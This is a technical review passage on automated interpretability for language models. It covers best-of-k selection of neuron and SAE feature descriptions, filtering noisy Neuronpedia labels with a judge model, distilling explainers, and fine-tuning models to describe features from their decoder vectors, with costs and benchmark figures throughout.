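Two common ways of improving a prompt lowered the scores. In a test on 1,000 neurons, GPT-4o mini's descriptions scored worse at every value of $k$ when the prompt had more than one worked example. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) also lowered scores, in a test on 2,000 neurons. Choi and colleagues suggest that both changes made the candidates less diverse, which would lower best-of-k scores because the method depends on differences between candidates. As they point out, this cannot explain why extra examples lowered scores when there was only one candidate. The chain-of-thought prompt also contained two worked examples instead of one, so its lower scores may not be due to the reasoning alone.

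These results may not apply to other pipelines. Puri and colleagues found that 20 worked examples improved descriptions of SAE features, though they used different examples and a different score. EleutherAI expected that having its explainer write out its reasoning would help it identify richer relations between tokens. Repeating the comparison on a few hundred units is safer when the explainer or the kind of unit is new.

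### How selection goes wrong

Some of the gain from best-of-k disappears on new excerpts. Choi and colleagues measured the loss for 100 neurons by choosing the best of 25 candidate descriptions on the validation exemplars and scoring it again on the test exemplars. The average score fell by 0.04, a small loss for training data, and the two scores were highly correlated. Repeating the test for all neurons would have taken 116 GPU-hours, so most of their published averages are validation scores and are probably slightly too high.

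The pipeline can often miss the best candidate even when the average loss is small. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) scored 105 Neuronpedia descriptions of 49 GPT-2 features, about two per feature, on two sets of excerpts. When each set was split in half, the top-scoring description differed between the halves for 25% of features in one set and 31% in the other, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Transluce's validation sets are larger than these halves, but choosing among 25 candidates is harder than choosing between two. Missing the best candidate often does no harm, since the top candidates may be paraphrases of each other, but it is more serious when they make different claims about the unit.

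Candidate descriptions of the same unit also need to be scored on the same excerpts, as Transluce's were, because simulation scores vary widely between samples of text. When van der Ben and colleagues kept the texts fixed and only reworded the descriptions, 86% to 93% of the variance in simulation scores came from stable differences between features.

Because the excerpts used for scoring mix top and random ones, a simulator can raise its score by telling which excerpts are active, even if it can't tell which tokens are. Chen calculated that on OpenAI's GPT-2 data, a predictor that knew each excerpt's average activation, and nothing about individual tokens, would score 0.288 on average over 400 neurons. GPT-4, predicting from the descriptions, scored 0.160. Selection can therefore favor a candidate description that names the topic of the top excerpts but misses the word or fragment that activates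 the unit.

Descriptions are hardly tested on weaker activations. Each part of Transluce's corpus contained about a third of a million conversations as well as web text, so the top 20 excerpts come from less than 0.01% of the sequences. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with a large influence on a particular output often have activations below this range, and that their descriptions may not fit such cases. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. An explainer trained on these descriptions learns to describe only the extreme end of a unit's range, and the usual scores miss this because they use the same kind of excerpt. Taking exemplars from the whole range would help, but it risks producing vaguer descriptions, as Paulo and colleagues saw.

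A fine-tuned simulator might learn to associate certain phrases with certain activations even though a person would not read them that way, and selection would then favor those phrases. Choi and colleagues list this as a limitation. The chosen descriptions for 100 neurons scored 0.61 on average with the fine-tuned simulator but 0.38 with a prompted Llama 3.1 70B. Descriptions written by a person gained almost as much, going from 0.34 to 0.55. They should have gained much less if the improvement came from associations that people don't share. This suggests that the fine-tuned simulator is mostly just better at the task, though the annotator could revise each description after seeing its score and may have learned which phrasings score well. Choi and colleagues propose a more direct solution, training the simulator on the activations that people would predict from each description.

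Simulators can also learn to predict activations without using the description. Chen trained a small model on excerpts from Neuronpedia to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. Most of the excerpts for these features were 17 tokens long with the strongest activation exactly in the middle, so the model could learn to predict the middle token. On excerpts cut at random positions, the model trained with descriptions scored 0.193. Transluce's web excerpts were random stretches of text, which should prevent this shortcut. Cutting public excerpts at random positions before training a simulator should also help, and training a second simulator without descriptions would show how much of the score remains.

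### Why public descriptions are noisy

Neuronpedia is an obvious source of training pairs because it has descriptions for a very large number of SAE features. A typical example is feature 12 of a layer-15 SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, described as "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history". A bot requested the description, and GPT-4o mini wrote it from a list of tokens and activations. The page shows no score for it, and no one generated several candidates or checked the description on other texts.

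The exemplars also come from a limited sample of text. For this SAE, Neuronpedia's pages use 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in all. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would appear about 31 times, and rarer features may have only a handful of exemplars. The descriptions also come from different recipes. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* recipe gives the explainer only 24 tokens around each peak activation, along with the ten tokens that the feature promotes most in the output. An explainer trained on a mixture of recipes would learn a mixture of styles.

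Some researchers use the descriptions without filtering. He et al. use unfiltered descriptions for a short first stage of training, before a second stage that rewards descriptions for activating the feature. One default description in their comparison was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about an HTML template fit this description well but did not activate the feature at all, which responds to the Dart programming language.

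Li and colleagues trained on Neuronpedia's descriptions without filtering, then examined 100 test features for which a judge model had given their explainer's answer the lowest possible score for similarity to the public description. The cause was a bad public description in 43.5% of these cases, a real error by the explainer in about 27%, a feature too rare to describe reliably in 18%, and a mistake by the judge in 11%. One feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia described it as technical terms for computation, while the trained explainer correctly described it as phrases that express a contrast. Because these were the worst cases, the share of bad descriptions among all features is probably lower. These cases still show that an explainer can learn something useful from noisy data, and that a test against the same noisy data will sometimes mark a better answer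 as wrong.

### Filtering them with a judge model

Meng and colleagues estimated the share of good descriptions by inspecting 200 random features from an SAE for layer 31 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top exemplars had no clear pattern in common, so no description could have been right. Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 of the remaining 45, or 11.5% of the whole sample. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, and the figure applies to a single SAE.

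To find the good pairs automatically, they used Qwen3-30B, an open model, as a judge. For each feature, it reads the description and up to 12 exemplars, each cut to at most 18 tokens on either side of the strongest activation. Double square brackets mark the strongest token, and other marks show the tokens that reach at least 60% of its activation. The judge then makes three assessments:

- whether the description fits the marked token in each exemplar
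- how consistent the marked tokens are with each other, ignoring the description, from 1 to 5
- how specific the description is, from 1 to 5

The instructions require a description to fit the marked token and its role in the sentence, not just the general topic. If the feature is active on the digit before a closing parenthesis, "closing parenthesis" is wrong because the marked token is the digit. Labels such as "sentence endings" normally get at most 2 for specificity.

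Features that pass go through a second round with a stricter prompt and the first eight exemplars. A pair needs the following scores:

| | Round 1 | Round 2, for training | Round 2, "gold" pairs for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | at least 3 | at least 4 | 5 |
| Specificity | at least 3 | at least 4 | 5 |
| Exemplars that fit the description | at least 75% | at least 87.5% | at least 87.5% |

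With eight exemplars, 87.5% means that at most one may fail to fit.

Meng and colleagues do not report what share of features passed, but the sizes of their data sets make it possible to estimate. For each SAE, they set aside 2,200 pairs for testing and then built the largest training set they could, choosing from sizes of 12,000, 24,000 and 48,000 pairs. The SAE from the manual check had enough pairs for 12,000 but not 24,000, so between about 14,000 and 26,000 of its 262,000 features (5% to 10%) must have passed. This is close to the 11.5% from the manual check. Three of the twelve SAEs reached 48,000, so at least 19% of their features passed, and the share was below 19% in the other nine.

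The team also checked 50 pairs that had passed and found them generally sound. But the judge receives only texts that activate the feature, so it can't detect a description that is too broad, like "the word stop" for the neuron that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop". Including a few non-activating excerpts that contain the described word or concept would expose this error, although someone would have to find or write them for each feature.

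Filtering also changes which features the explainer learns from. The pairs that passed were concentrated among features with low index numbers. The Matryoshka design of these SAEs trains the first features to reconstruct the subject model's vectors on their own, so they tend to capture broader patterns. An explainer trained on the filtered pairs gets much cleaner examples, but few from the messy features that make up most of the SAE.

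## Training a small model to describe units from example texts

Sampling many candidate descriptions and keeping the best works well, but most of the money is spent on candidates that are discarded. Distillation can reduce this cost. It usually means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the student reads a unit's exemplars and learns to write the best candidate description, so that it needs fewer attempts, ideally just one. Choi and colleagues did this twice, and their work is still the main example of training an explainer to describe language model units from text.

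### Transluce's two rounds

In the first round, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the 4,000 best-of-50 descriptions that the model itself had written before fine-tuning. Training lasted one epoch, a single pass through the examples.

Each training example pairs a neuron's bracketed exemplars with the winning description. One neuron's exemplars include a request for Python code about upper confidence bounds, a passage on the settings of Q-learning, and a sentence about off-policy learning. The distilled model described it as "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning (e.g., 'off-policy', 'learning', 'confidence rate')". Training doesn't show the model the scores or the losing candidates, so it has to learn from the exemplars alone what kind of description tends to win.

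The students' prompts left out the worked example that the untrained model's prompt included, both during and after training. A worked example shows a model what a good answer looks like, which the students learned from thousands of training examples.

The distilled GPT-4o mini's best-of-25 descriptions of every neuron became Transluce's public database. For the second round, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database's descriptions of 8,000 random neurons, using the same input format. This gave them up to 16,000 training examples, four times as many as in the first round. They do not report how many epochs they trained Llama for.

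Putting brackets around a single token can break a character into meaningless symbols, because Llama's tokenizer splits some characters across several tokens. The explainer then has to infer the marked text, and training does not remove this weakness in the format.

### Fewer attempts for the same score

Choi and colleagues compared the three explainers on 2,000 neurons they had not used for training. They plotted the average score of the best candidate against the number of candidates. With 50 candidates, the distilled GPT-4o mini reached a score that the untrained model would need about 150 to match. The 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer scored only slightly higher than the distilled GPT-4o mini, so the second round helped much less than the first. The 150 is probably an extrapolation, because the team fitted each curve to the first 25 candidates and reports checking the untrained model's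 curve only up to 50.

Each student's curve also has a higher ceiling than its teacher's. If training only made the teacher's good descriptions more frequent, both models would reach the same best description after enough attempts. The student may instead be writing descriptions that its teacher would almost never produce. For example, it may have learned from other neurons that a list of word fragments can be the right answer. Alternatively, the ceilings may be unreliable, since they are extrapolated from 25 candidates to infinitely many. The published curves aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but this hardly matters to anyone who plans to sample 25 times.

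The simulator that scored the students had also selected their training examples, so a student could improve its score by learning which phrasings this simulator scores highly. Choi and colleagues repeated their test of the bracket format with a second, prompted simulator, but they report no such check for the gains from distillation. The 8B explainer's narrow lead deserves particular caution because the explainer and the simulator are both fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and may interpret text in similar ways. It would be safer to say that the small open model matches the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

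### Why a student can beat its teacher's average attempt

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would do only as well as the teacher's average attempt. These students do better because they copy only the winners. Suppose the teacher writes a good description of some unit on a share $p$ of its attempts. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is good is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 5\%$ and $k = 50$, 92% of the training examples for such units are good, even though 95% of the teacher's attempts are bad. A student that learned perfectly from these examples would write a good description on its first attempt 92% of the time.

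The real student falls far short of that. If 50 of its attempts are equivalent to 150 of the teacher's, each attempt is equivalent to three of the teacher's and has a $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%, chance of producing a good description. Training has nearly tripled the success rate, but most of the benefit of selection has not carried over, probably because selection relied on a simulator and a separate set of exemplars, and the student has neither when it writes. It can learn that quoting the active tokens tends to score well and that vague phrases about "technical information" do not, but it can't test whether its guess about a particular neuron is right.

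The same arithmetic may explain why the second round added so little. With a 14% chance per attempt, the best of 25 is good about 98% of the time, so the second training set had only a slightly larger share of good descriptions than the first. A third round would probably add even less. These percentages are only illustrative, because real scores are not simply good or bad and $p$ varies a lot between neurons. Still, they show why distillation reduces the need for sampling but doesn't eliminate it. Choi and colleagues still sampled 25 descriptions per end after the first round.

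### What distillation saves

Describing every neuron cost Transluce $21,125, three quarters of it for API calls and the rest for the simulator. That is $0.046 per neuron, or $0.023 for each end of a neuron's activation range. An SAE feature has only one end, so describing an SAE with 131,072 features would take a seventh as many descriptions and cost about $3,000 at 2024 prices.

Nearly all of the API cost was for input. The model read 50.8 billion tokens and wrote 595 million. The bill matches OpenAI's rate at the time for a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, which gives $15,237 for input and $714 for output. Each candidate came from a new selection of exemplars, so the model had to read a whole new prompt for each one, and the cost grew in proportion to the number of attempts.

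The table below applies these rates to an SAE with 131,072 features, on the assumption that the three-to-one ratio for neurons also holds for SAE features. It uses OpenAI's price for the untrained model, which was half the price for the fine-tuned one.

| Explainer | Candidates per feature | Generating | Scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o mini | 150 | $6,840 | $4,430 | $11,270 |
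| Distilled GPT-4o mini | 50 | $4,560 | $1,480 | $6,040 |
| Distilled GPT-4o mini | 25 | $2,280 | $740 | $3,020 |
| Distilled GPT-4o mini | 1 | $90 | $30 | $120 |

The top two rows should give descriptions of equal quality, so distillation cuts the bill by a little under half. Scoring costs fall by two thirds, in line with the number of candidates, but generating costs fall by only one third because the fine-tuned model cost twice as much per token. The bottom row has the largest saving, with a bill 25 times smaller than for the best of 25, but no published result shows that a single attempt by either student matches that quality.

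The training itself takes little compute. The first student's 4,000 examples, at roughly 2,200 tokens each, total about 9 million tokens, while the finished model went on to process 50.8 billion.

The 8B explainer could also remove the API calls. Each call to the distilled GPT-4o mini cost Transluce $0.0007. Scoring one candidate with the simulator cost around $0.0002 and involves reading 25 excerpts of up to 95 tokens, about as much text as an explainer's prompt. As a rough estimate, the 8B explainer might therefore save up to two thirds of the cost, though the true saving would be smaller because an explainer also has to write its answer one token at a time. It would also be slower. Transluce was short of GPUs and found that it could get descriptions more efficiently through the API, so it used GPT-4o mini for the public database even though the 8B explainer scored slightly higher.

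These figures exclude the pass over the corpus that collects the exemplars. Both students still need this pass, and for a larger subject model it could be a substantial part of the total.

Cheaper models have lowered costs far more than distillation has. In 2023, Lee and colleagues paid about $200 per 1,000 neurons for GPT-4 to write descriptions with five different prompts, or $0.04 per description. At that price, Transluce's 22.9 million candidate descriptions would have cost more than $900,000. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a description from the distilled GPT-4o mini costs more than three times as much as one from a prompted Llama 70B.

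### Few successors

Few researchers have since fine-tuned a model to describe neurons or SAE features from example texts. Feldhus and Kopf's survey of November 2025 lists 16 studies. People wrote the descriptions in two of them, and the other 14 used language models, nearly all general ones such as GPT-4, Claude or Gemini. Only Transluce's study used an explainer trained for the task, which the survey lists simply as GPT-4o mini. When He and colleagues sorted existing methods in June 2026, they had one group for prompted models that read example texts and another for trained models that read feature vectors, but none for trained models that read example texts.

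Newer systems that work from exemplars mostly improve the steps around the explainer. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the work between several prompted agents and compares its descriptions with ones its developers generated by following Transluce's approach. *DECODE* (2026) has three general models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) describe each SAE feature and measures how much they agree. For vision networks, MILAN was already a trained captioner in 2022. *LINE* (2026) instead uses Llama 3.1 8B, without training it for the task, to propose descriptions and refine them over several rounds.

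Transluce has also moved from exemplars to vectors. In its later work with MIT, Li and colleagues gave their explainer a vector, and the explainers Transluce has published since 2024 take vectors too.

The original 8B explainer is still in use, though. *ADAG* applied it and its simulator, without further training, to groups of neurons that work together when Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The brackets went around the tokens that contributed most to the neurons' activity, instead of the tokens on which the neurons were active. For eight groups, the best of 20 descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.774, compared with 0.779 for descriptions by an expert who read the same texts. Eight groups are too few to show that the two are equal, but the explainer clearly worked on a kind of data it wasn't trained on.

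The student still depends on sampling. In the same experiments, scores rose substantially when the developers went from 5 descriptions per group to 20. Specializing also limits the student to reading text with marked tokens, so to describe how each group affects the model's next word, the developers had to use a prompted general model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Other researchers use only the descriptions that the first student wrote. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of how Llama handles ethical questions, uses them to classify active neurons but does not check individual descriptions against its own prompts.

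No one seems to have tested why so few researchers adopted this approach, but cost is a plausible reason. General models get cheaper and better every year, and they need no training set or simulator. A distilled text reader saves money on repeated attempts, but that saving shrinks as prices fall. It also needs a pass over the corpus, which a model that reads the unit's vector can skip.

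## Fine-tuning a model to describe a feature from its vector

The decoder direction of an SAE feature has as many entries as the subject model's residual-stream vectors, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers can therefore insert it into a language model's processing in place of a word's vector and ask the model what the word means. They first tried this with models that had not been trained for the task, which gave unreliable answers, and then began to train models for it.

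### Asking an untrained model

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) had LLaMA-2-70B-Chat interpret its own hidden vectors. They ran the model on a text and saved the vector of one token at one layer. Then they ran it on a prompt containing a few placeholder tokens and a request to summarize the message, and at layer 3 they replaced the placeholders' vectors with the saved one. The later layers processed the saved vector as if it were the message, and the model wrote a summary. In a test on descriptions of small game worlds, the answers gave the right state of an object 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer. The prompt offered two states, so guessing would be right about half the time.

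A language model also tends to keep writing after it has summarized the vector. Given a vector that encodes only Mount Everest, it may write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". SelfIE therefore scores each word by its probability with the vector inserted minus its probability without it. "Everest" should score high, and "attraction" should score low if the preceding words alone make it likely.

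Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) describe the general method in *Patchscopes*. The researcher chooses a model to read the vector, a prompt, the position and layer at which to insert the vector, and a function that transforms it before insertion. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this method to follow how a model works out a name. As the last token of "Alexander the Great" passed through the layers, the descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander the Great. They also point out that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the description shows what a model can work out from the vector, which may be more than the vector itself contains. This limit applies to every method in this section.

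Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, applied the idea to features of Gemma 2B. They asked the model for the meaning of the word "X", replaced the vector of X at layer 2 with the feature's decoder direction times a scale, and let the model finish the sentence. The result depended heavily on the scale, which has no single correct value because a feature can be weakly or strongly active. When the scale was too low, the model wrote a range of contradictory explanations. When it was too high, the explanations were so generic that they would fit almost any word, for example that X refers to "something specific". Because all of these explanations are fluent, someone who doesn't already know the feature can't easily tell which one to believe. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues note in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) that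 the best scale also differs from one vector to the next, and that for most vectors only a narrow range works.

To choose the scale automatically, Kharlapenko and colleagues generated explanations at 32 scales and combined two signals. The first was the similarity between the feature's direction and the vector of the last prompt token at layer 16, where a trace of the feature should appear if the model has registered it. This similarity keeps rising after the explanations have become generic. The second was the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction for the first word of its answer. This entropy often dips near the best scale and then rises. Combining the signals placed the best scale in the top three much more often than using either alone.

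The team then manually checked 100 features where a judge model had found that the self-explanation disagreed with Neuronpedia's description. On a strict reading, only Neuronpedia's description was right for 21 and only the self-explanation for 20. The two did about equally well on these features, but Neuronpedia's descriptions are a weak baseline because GPT-3.5 wrote each one from a few exemplars.

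Some errors had little to do with scale. One feature fires on words that start with "Char", and Gemma described it as a gift (presumably by way of "charity") or as something beautiful or charming. Gemma was explaining what such a word might mean, but the feature only tracks its spelling. A second prompt that asked Gemma to repeat the word four times partly recovered the spelling.

*Self-explaining SAE features* applied this method to text, but it also works on images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) adds a vision feature's decoder direction at every position of a blank white image and prompts the model to describe the image.

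### Inserting the vector as a token

Li and colleagues kept the insertion and trained the model that does the reading. Their subject model was Llama-3.1-8B, with public SAEs that have about 131,000 features for each layer, and their reference descriptions came from Neuronpedia. One training step works like this:

1. Take the decoder direction $v$ of a feature at layer $\ell$.
2. Write a prompt such as "What does X mean at layer 12?" and use $v$ as the embedding of X. An embedding is the vector that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, so every layer of the explainer gets to process $v$.
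3. Compute the probability that the explainer assigns to the reference description $d$, and adjust the explainer to raise it.

The training loss is the cross-entropy on the description:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\big[\log p(d \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell)\big].$$

$p$ is the explainer's probability for the whole description, the product of its probabilities for each token in turn, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training features. $\Pi_\ell$ is a matrix that converts the subject model's vectors to the explainer's size. The explainer can take $v$ directly if the two sizes match; otherwise, training also has to fit a separate $\Pi_\ell$ for each layer. For example, when Llama-3.1-70B, whose vectors have 8,192 entries, explains the 8B model, each $\Pi_\ell$ contains about 34 million numbers.

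Training removed most of the unreliability. GPT-4.1 mini gave each description a five-point rating by comparing it with Neuronpedia's, and Li and colleagues converted the ratings to a score from 0 to 100. On 1,550 unseen features, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 after training. The untrained model scored 40.1, even though the team tried five scales for each feature's vector and reported the best answer. The gap was smaller for simulation scores, also from 0 to 100, with 45.1 for the trained model and 36.4 for the untrained one.

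To test whether the explainer was doing little more than looking up a similar feature from its training data, the team gave each new feature the description of the training feature with the closest direction. This lookup scored 58.5, so lookup accounts for a large part of the explainer's performance but clearly not all of it. All scores were lower on a second subject model, Gemma-2-9B, where the trained explainer reached 43.5, the lookup 32.4 and the untrained model 24.1.

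The team also compared two ways of training the explainer. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix as a product of two narrow matrices. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, scoring 76.0 with the judge and 45.6 in simulation, against 76.2 and 45.1. There is therefore little reason to use full fine-tuning here, and a LoRA correction also takes much less storage and is easy to switch off.

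The layer number in the prompt had little effect on the description. When Li and colleagues removed it or gave a wrong one, about three quarters of the description's tokens stayed the same. They suggest that directions have roughly similar meanings from layer to layer, which would also explain why the lookup worked better when it could search all layers instead of only the feature's own layer.

### Adding the vector at the SAE's own layer

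Meng and colleagues insert the vector deeper in the model. Their system, SAEVerbalizer, starts from a copy of the subject model (Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4 or 27 billion parameters) and adds the decoder direction at the same layer that the SAE was trained on. The prompt is the same for every feature and ends with the words "The target concept is:". The injection goes into its last four tokens, by this rule:

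$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v, \qquad \bar n = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\lVert h_s\rVert, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

- $h_s$ is the residual-stream vector of token $s$ before the injection, and $h'_s$ is the same vector afterwards.
- $S$ is the number of tokens that receive the injection, four by default.
- $\hat v$ is the decoder direction $v$ scaled to length 1, which removes any difference in length between features.
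- $\bar n$ is the average length of the $S$ vectors before the injection.
- $\alpha$ is the injection strength, 0.2 by default.

If the four vectors have lengths 90, 100, 100 and 110, their average is 100, so each gets an added vector of length 20 in the feature's direction. If that direction is at right angles to a token's own vector of length 100, the token's vector turns by about 11 degrees. The added vector is small and scales with the average length of the existing vectors, so the method does not have to search for a scale for each feature.

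During training, the embeddings and all layers up to and including the injection layer stay frozen, while the later layers, the final normalization and the output head learn to produce the reference description. The frozen layers never process the injected vector, so training them would achieve little. Freezing them also preserves the space in which the SAE's directions have their meaning. The loss is again cross-entropy on the description tokens alone. The largest runs took about two hours on four A100 GPUs.

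When a vector is injected at its SAE's own layer and that layer is late, the model has few layers left to process it. Meng and colleagues measured reference agreement, the share of test features for which a judge model decides that the new description matches Neuronpedia's. With 12,000 training pairs, the 27B explainer reached 48.1% at layer 16, about 40% at layers 31 and 40, and 24.5% at layer 53. The smaller 4B and 1B explainers reached 32.9% and 19.6% at their earliest tested layers. Each configuration has its own SAE, so some of these differences may come from the features themselves. Li and colleagues avoid late injection by inserting every vector at the bottom of the model, whichever layer it came from.

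Agreement is a lenient standard here, because the judge accepts a description that is broader or narrower than the reference, or that has a strong direct association with it. All test features also passed the same filtering as the training data, which most features of these SAEs fail. The percentages therefore apply only to features that have a fairly clear pattern and a good reference description.

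Still, training seems to have taught the explainer to describe spelling patterns, which the untrained models could not do well. For a feature that fires on "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume", the 27B explainer wrote "gu- prefix", whereas Gemma 2B missed a similar pattern with "Char". The team selected this case and a few others, so it shows that the explainer can describe spelling but not how often it does.

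The first training stage of SAEExplainer, by He and colleagues, also teaches a model to turn inserted vectors into existing descriptions.

### Models that answer any question about an activation

A feature describer answers one fixed question about a direction, while a related group of models takes the activations from a particular text and answers any question the user asks about them. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, ran a model on prompts that began with an added instruction, had GPT write questions and answers about that instruction, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer the questions from the activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added yes-or-no classification questions and the task of predicting nearby words, for about a million examples in all. Their oracles could sometimes name a secret word that a fine-tuned model hinted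 at but never stated. They also tried training on SAE features, but the results were too mixed to justify the extra complexity. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles often give vague or invented answers, and that they can score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that. A feature describer can't take this shortcut, because a decoder direction has no surrounding text to reconstruct. Oracles also give no measure of confidence in their answers. For free-text answers, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that the best-calibrated substitute was the agreement among twenty sampled answers.

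### Where and how strongly to insert

Many of the untrained explanations failed because of scale, so the most informative experiment by Meng and colleagues varied the injection strength. They trained and tested the 27B explainer at six values of $\alpha$. Agreement was 18.9% at 0.01, where the injection turns a token's vector by about half a degree. It was 50.6% at 0.1 and between 52.3% and 53.6% from 0.2 to 1. With 1,000 test features the margin of error is about ±3 points, so the results from 0.1 upward are roughly equal. This includes $\alpha = 1$, where the added vector is as long as the token's own.

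An explainer can apparently learn to read vectors at almost any strength above a minimum, as long as the strength is the same in training and use. The experiment doesn't show that an explainer trained at strength 0.2 would work on a vector at strength 1, so anyone using a released explainer should keep the strength it was trained with.

Other changes made as little difference. Meng and colleagues tried five wordings of the prompt, four choices of which tokens receive the vector, and a variant that shrinks the original vector by a factor of $1-\alpha$ before adding the new one. Agreement ranged from 51.2% to 54.1% across these changes at strengths of 0.2 and above.

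Researchers disagree about whether to add the feature's vector to the token's own vector or replace the token's vector with it. Karvonen and colleagues add it after the second layer, scaled to the full length of the token's vector, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. They chose addition because replacement made the activations grow excessively during training. Bauer and colleagues also tried replacing the token embedding and report that every such run on Qwen3-8B did significantly worse, although they did not run a formal comparison. They suspect that the vectors before the first layer differ too much from those in later layers, so an activation inserted there is in the wrong "basis". But Li and colleagues insert at that point, and their explainer works. They also found that, for untrained models, inserting at any of the first few layers worked about equally well.

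The two findings may not conflict. Bauer and colleagues inserted raw activations from several tokens for open-ended questions, while Li and colleagues trained on a single SAE direction with one fixed task, a setup that is probably less sensitive to how the vector is inserted. No one seems to have compared the two kinds of insertion on the same features. Adding a normalized vector looks like the safer choice for a new explainer, because it worked for both the oracles and SAEVerbalizer and removes differences in length between features.

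Strength may matter more for oracles than for feature describers. When Bauer and colleagues doubled it, their overall benchmark score barely changed, but a score for avoiding invented details rose from 79% to 85%.

Meng and colleagues also ran two informal tests of whether the explainer responds to the vector itself. In the first, they injected two directions at once, each at half strength. Combining a feature for love and enthusiasm with one for coffee gave "love of coffee", and combining river names with overflowing gave "river overflow". In the second, they reversed single directions. This changed one feature's description from "lessons learned" to "lesson plan". Reversing a second feature about lessons, whose direction was almost unrelated to the first, gave the same phrase. These examples are hand-picked, but an explainer that only matched each vector to a memorized label would be unlikely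 to combine two labels into a sensible phrase.

### How many descriptions it takes

Both teams found that training on a small share of an SAE's features gives most of the benefit. Meng and colleagues trained the 27B explainer on increasing numbers of filtered pairs from one SAE with about 262,000 features. The table gives the share of test features on which the explainer agreed with the reference. The "clearest" features passed the strictest version of the filter, and the last column covers only those with low index numbers, which tend to capture broader patterns.

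| Training pairs | Typical filtered features | Clearest features | Clearest, low index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 3,000 | 38.4% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
| 6,000 | 41.8% | 44.2% | 76.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 24,000 | 51.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

Training on the first 1,500 pairs, about 0.6% of the SAE's features, raised agreement on typical features from 1.6% to 36.4%. The next 46,500 pairs added 16 points, about 3 for each doubling of the data. Agreement on broad features leveled off almost immediately. Agreement on the rest was still improving slowly at 48,000 pairs, but each row comes from a single training run, so differences of 2 or 3 points could be noise.

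The 1.6% in the first row understates what the untrained model can do, because Meng and colleagues gave it the same fixed strength and prompt as the trained explainer, without the search over scales that untrained methods need. Much of the jump to 36.4% may therefore come from the model learning what the task is and what a short label looks like, which it can do quickly with a small training set.

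When Li and colleagues cut their data to 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, the explainer reached 71% of its final judge score and 80% of its final simulation score on unseen SAE features. It reached 89% of its final simulation score on whole activations and 81% on differences between activations, though it had trained on neither kind of vector. With the same data, the lookup method reached 55% to 75% of its final scores, which were lower than the explainer's.

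These percentages overstate the gain from the small training set, because an untrained model already scores far above zero. Based on the published final scores, 80% of the simulation score is about 36, which the untrained model also achieved with the best of five scales. The judge score is a better measure of the gain, since 71% of the final score is about 54, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 58.5 for a lookup that can search all the training features. So with 0.8% of the data, the explainer is almost as good as a lookup with the full set, but well below its own final score.

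The explainer trained on 1,024 examples from each of 31 layers, about 32,000 in total, and training on one layer's features probably helped it describe those of other layers. The results from Meng and colleagues are better evidence for how many examples a single SAE needs. Someone describing one SAE could reasonably start with a few thousand good pairs and should expect noticeable gains up to about 12,000.

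### What the method saves and what it needs

After training, the explainer describes each feature in one short generation, without running a corpus through the subject model to collect exemplars. SAEVerbalizer's prompt has roughly 50 tokens and its answer at most 15, while each of Transluce's candidate descriptions took about 2,200 tokens of input. Each token may take more compute, because the explainer is usually a version of the subject model and so is larger when the subject model is larger.

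The method requires access to the model's internals, because the user must overwrite or add to vectors in the middle of a run. The usual commercial interfaces do not allow this. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, but their team included researchers from Anthropic, which makes the model. Li and colleagues also found in early experiments that their explainers performed poorly on features from outside the residual stream, perhaps because a vector has to go back into the same kind of place it came from.

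The method also needs existing descriptions. For public SAEs, Neuronpedia has already run the corpus pass and generated the descriptions. For an SAE with no descriptions, someone must first write them from exemplars, but only for a fraction of the features. In the SAE behind the table above, at least 19% of features passed the filter, so 1,500 good pairs would take at most about 8,000 features. Meng and colleagues say this filtering takes a lot of computation and list it as a limitation. If an explainer also works on other SAEs or models, the same work serves more features.

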